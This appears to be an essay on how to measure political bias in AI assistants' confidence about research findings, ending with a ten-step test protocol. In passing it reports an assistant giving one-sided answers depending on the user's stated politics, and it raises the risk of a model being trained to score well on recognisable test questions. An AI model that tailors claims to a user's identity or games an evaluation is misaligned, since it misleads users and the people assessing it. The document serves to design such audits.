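Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used a faster method, drawing questions from plans for economic experiments whose results first appeared after the models' cutoff dates. She searched for earlier disclosures of the results and asked the models to flag any they recalled. The models flagged none in the papers she kept but some in papers she had already excluded, which suggests the check can work. Of about 14,100 questions, only 1,459 remained after matching and screening, mostly because the papers contained no single number that answered the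 question. If researchers were more likely to leave out results that embarrass one political side, an answer key built this way would be slanted too.

Expert ratings cover far more subjects, but experts make mistakes. If the experts' ratings are wrong for a random quarter of the findings, the measured gap shrinks by half, from 16 points to 8. Errors that favor one political side are worse, because they can create a false gap or hide a real one. A panel with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning experts would help, though it would be hard to recruit in some fields.

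Systematic reviews usually grade the evidence for a finding instead of declaring it true. Researchers could take two findings with the same grade, one that suits each political side, and check whether an assistant is equally confident about both. This would measure consistency with the reviewers rather than accuracy, but it is still worth doing for subjects such as gun laws, where few new trials are likely.

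### How predictable are research results?

No forecaster can be sure which findings will replicate, so it would be unfair to expect near-certainty from an assistant. SCORE tried two ways of collecting human forecasts. In Replication Markets, people traded assets whose value depended on the results of replications, and in repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before judging it. The Center for Open Science reports that the best version of each was right about 76% or 78% of the time, but picking the best of several scoring methods afterwards makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* tested both on 37 replications and found a median accuracy of 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups.

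Machines have done worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that SCORE's three automated systems could not tell claims that would replicate from claims that wouldn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition. In the first round, on 132 claims, none of the ten teams beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. In the second round, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

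The third round suggests that calibration on one subject may not carry over to another. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a switch from general social science to research on health behaviour, where 46% of claims replicated instead of 52–55%. The programs could still tell which claims were more likely to replicate, as 61% of the fifth they rated highest did so, compared with 29% of the fifth they rated lowest. But they were overconfident about the claims they rated highly, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. With just 41 claims, some of this may be luck.

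Language models are better at predicting the results of experiments than these scores might suggest. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The model simulated the answers of American participants, and the researchers compared those answers between conditions to get its predictions. These were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, and they stayed accurate for studies unpublished at the model's cutoff date. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. However, the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects, so a model whose predictions correlate well with actual results can still give bad advice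 about how large an effect is.

Vivalt also asked the newer models she tested for ranges that should contain the published result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75–83% of the time, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, did so 65% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, as they should. These results are the best evidence so far that a model can estimate its own uncertainty about social science. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple guess based on the average effect in the other papers.

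Vivalt didn't divide the results by politics, and 36 papers would have been too few to learn much from doing so. Accuracy does seem to vary by subject. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on 319 published field experiments in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time but did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western countries. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) found that simulated participants were less likely to reproduce the original results in studies of race and ethics. Both studies used a model that is now old, and neither measured whether the model's errors favoured a political side.

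### Reversing the result

One test works without knowing which findings are correct. Researchers take a description of a study, write a second version that reverses only the result, and ask the model in separate conversations to rate the method. Suppose the study compares burglary in 60 cities before and after they hired more police officers. Burglaries fell by 8% in one version and rose by 8% in the other. If the model rates the method 8 out of 10 when burglaries fell and 5 when they rose, the result has influenced its rating, because the method is the same in both versions.

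People routinely fail this test. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) discusses a review of 51 experiments in which participants judged almost identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. Liberals and conservatives both found the information more convincing when it suited them, and to about the same extent. The psychologists in the 1970s who preferred the flattering version of a manuscript on student activists showed the same bias.

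Two critics, Jonathan Baron and John Jost, objected that this can be rational. Someone with good reason to believe that police reduce crime should be suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. Ditto and his colleagues reply with a distinction from Bayes' theorem:

odds after the study = odds before the study × strength of the new evidence

Prior beliefs belong in the first term on the right. Suppose a study multiplies the odds of a claim by four. A person who began at even odds should end at 4 to 1, and a person who began at 1 to 9 should end at 4 to 9. They still disagree about the claim, but they can agree that the study should multiply the odds by four. The review therefore included only experiments that asked people to judge the information itself, and left out those that asked only what they now believed about the subject.

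The reply is good but incomplete. A very surprising result is some evidence of a hidden mistake, just as a bathroom scale that shows your weight as 300 kilograms is probably faulty. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing studies where the model assigns about equal probability to both results before it sees either. They can also include non-political studies with equally surprising results. If the model marks those down by the same amount, it is responding to how surprising the results are rather than to which side they favor.

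A variant uses arithmetic, so there is a correct answer. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed people a small table about cities with and without a gun ban. The table was designed to mislead at first glance. Suppose crime fell in 225 of 300 cities with a ban and in 105 of 125 cities without one. The larger number suggests that the ban worked, but crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without. Researchers can swap the "ban" and "no ban" labels and see whether the model checks the percentages more carefully when the misleading answer is unwelcome to one side. This table may be too easy for the strongest current models, so a useful version would need to mislead more subtly.

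Several experiments on models come close to the reversed-result test. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four political experiments and found that the models' answers didn't follow the human pattern. The models could still be politically biased in a way that people aren't, and many declined to answer so often that the researchers had to drop them from parts of the analysis. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their beliefs on non-political reasoning problems when new evidence conflicts with what they have concluded, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. *EconCausal* (2025), the benchmark on which Lee and colleagues built their test, includes a task in which the model sees an earlier study with its result deliberately falsified and must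 predict what a related study found. Adding political labels to that task would bring it very close to a reversed-result test.

### From prose to a number

Testing calibration requires a numerical measure of confidence, but assistants mostly express confidence in words. The simplest solution is to ask the model for a percentage. Wang and colleagues found that these percentages can be far off even when the model's judgements are comparatively good. In their study, GPT-5-mini's ratings of texts agreed with human ratings better than any other model's, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 47 percentage points.

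Users also don't normally see a stated percentage. A model could say "85%" when a researcher asks and "some studies suggest" when a worried parent does. Researchers should therefore also test the wording by asking readers what probability each answer conveys. To keep readers' politics from affecting their estimates, researchers can replace the topics with letters, so that "a higher minimum wage probably reduces employment" becomes "A probably reduces B".

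This masking matters because every kind of grader has biases. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), liberals and conservatives were both worse at spotting biased wording in statements that matched their own politics. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists research showing that model graders favour long answers and their own writing, and mark down expressions of uncertainty. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that model reviewers gave the same scientific paper a higher score when it used more confident language, and the increase was often large enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. A grader like that would reward an overconfident assistant, and in a reversed-result test it would mistake a change of tone for a change of result. The two versions of a study must therefore have the same wording apart from the result.

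Using several graders helps only if their errors differ. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used models from different developers, including Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, partly because most leading models share a left-of-centre lean. A sample of answers graded by people from the left and the right would show whether that was enough to offset the lean.

Researchers should also test each claim in both positive and negative form, because the direction can affect how much a model hedges. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), graders scored how much 11 models hedged when arguing for and against positions on 14 topics. In all 16 languages tested, the models hedged more when arguing against a position, by between 0.18 and 0.71 points on a five-point scale. If a test put most of the left's claims in positive form ("X reduces Y") and most of the right's in negative form, this difference could look like political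 bias.

### Which side does a finding suit?

Lee and colleagues relied mainly on language models to judge which side a result suited. A more convincing method is to ask people on each side which result they would welcome, before anyone knows the answer, and keep only the claims on which the two sides clearly differ. This would exclude questions like the effect of immigration on support for welfare, where supporters of immigration disagree about which result they hope for. Labelling mistakes usually make bias look smaller. If a tenth of the labels on each side were wrong, the 16-point gap would shrink to 12.8 points.

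The two sets of claims may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with politics. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found that models' accuracy on the effects of policies depended on how intuitive those effects were. It classes the results of minimum wage increases in New Jersey and Britain as counterintuitive, and the result of Australia's gun buyback as obvious. If one side's correct claims were less intuitive, a model with no political bias would still be less reliable about them. Users would still be misled, but the developer would need a different remedy. Researchers should therefore have people rate how surprising each result is, and compare claims with similar ratings.

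### Asking more than once

Many users don't stop at the first answer. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users with different views on abortion also asked about gun control and then pressed for a straight answer. Grok usually hedged its first answer, whoever was asking. But over the whole conversation, 35% of its answers to strongly pro-life users were a bare "Yes" to free access to guns, compared with 7% for users who gave no identity and none for pro-choice users. A test that stopped after one question would have missed most of this difference. Two of the graders also handled the one-word answers differently from each other.

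Pressure alone should never change an assistant's confidence in a factual claim. If a user says "everyone knows gun laws don't work" and the assistant drops from 70% to 50%, it has changed its confidence without new evidence. A change is appropriate if the user cites a good study that the assistant had missed. A test should include both kinds of reply. It should also vary how the user introduces themselves, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that models tend to assume an unidentified questioner is an academic.

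### A protocol

1. Publish the plan before asking the model anything. State the smallest gap that would matter, how many claims are needed to detect it, and what will count as holding up.
2. Collect claims from trials and replications that are under way but haven't reported. Detecting an 8-point gap takes about 400 independent studies per side. A test with 100 per side can find only large gaps.
3. Ask equal numbers of people on the left and right which result they would welcome. Keep the claims on which they clearly differ, and add non-political claims for comparison.
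4. Have other people rate how surprising each possible result would be.
5. Put each claim to the assistant in positive and negative form, several times, in the words an ordinary user would choose. Leave web search on, and save every answer before the results come out.
6. Repeat the questions with a user who sounds progressive, one who sounds conservative and one who gives no hint. Press for a straight answer, once without new evidence and once with it.
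7. Record the percentage the model states, and separately the confidence that readers see in its prose once the subject has been masked.
8. When the results arrive, calculate the signed gap for each side, the difference between the sides and its confidence interval, treating claims from the same study as one cluster. Report the Brier score and ECE alongside.
9. Run the reversed-result test on a separate set of studies, with equal numbers whose original result suits each side.
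10. Release the claims, answers and code, and let critics from both sides choose some of the claims for the next round.

Finding 800 suitable studies would probably take several years and the cooperation of many research groups. A smaller test could start now by checking answers against replication results, provided its organisers publish the wide margin of error.

### What the protocol could not detect

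The protocol would miss errors on questions that no forthcoming study will settle. For example, there won't be a randomised trial of whether more guns cause more murders in American cities, so an assistant that is even-handed about new job training schemes might be badly slanted about guns without the protocol detecting it. Comparing the assistant's confidence with the grades that systematic reviews give the evidence would cover part of this gap, but the comparison would only be as reliable as the reviews.

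Opposite errors can also cancel out among findings that suit the same political side, just as they can in the total. Suppose that, among findings that suit the left, a model is 10 points overconfident about welfare and 10 points underconfident about policing. On average, it will look perfectly calibrated for the left. Checking each subject separately would reveal the errors, but would require hundreds of studies on each one.

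The test also wouldn't detect a flaw that the assistant shares with the research, such as a confounder that neither a study nor its replication controls for. It would exclude questions that researchers avoid.

An assistant can also be well calibrated on every claim and still mislead people through what it leaves out. A company that knew the protocol could train its model to do well on claims that look like test questions, which is a good reason to keep each new set of questions secret until the model has answered them.
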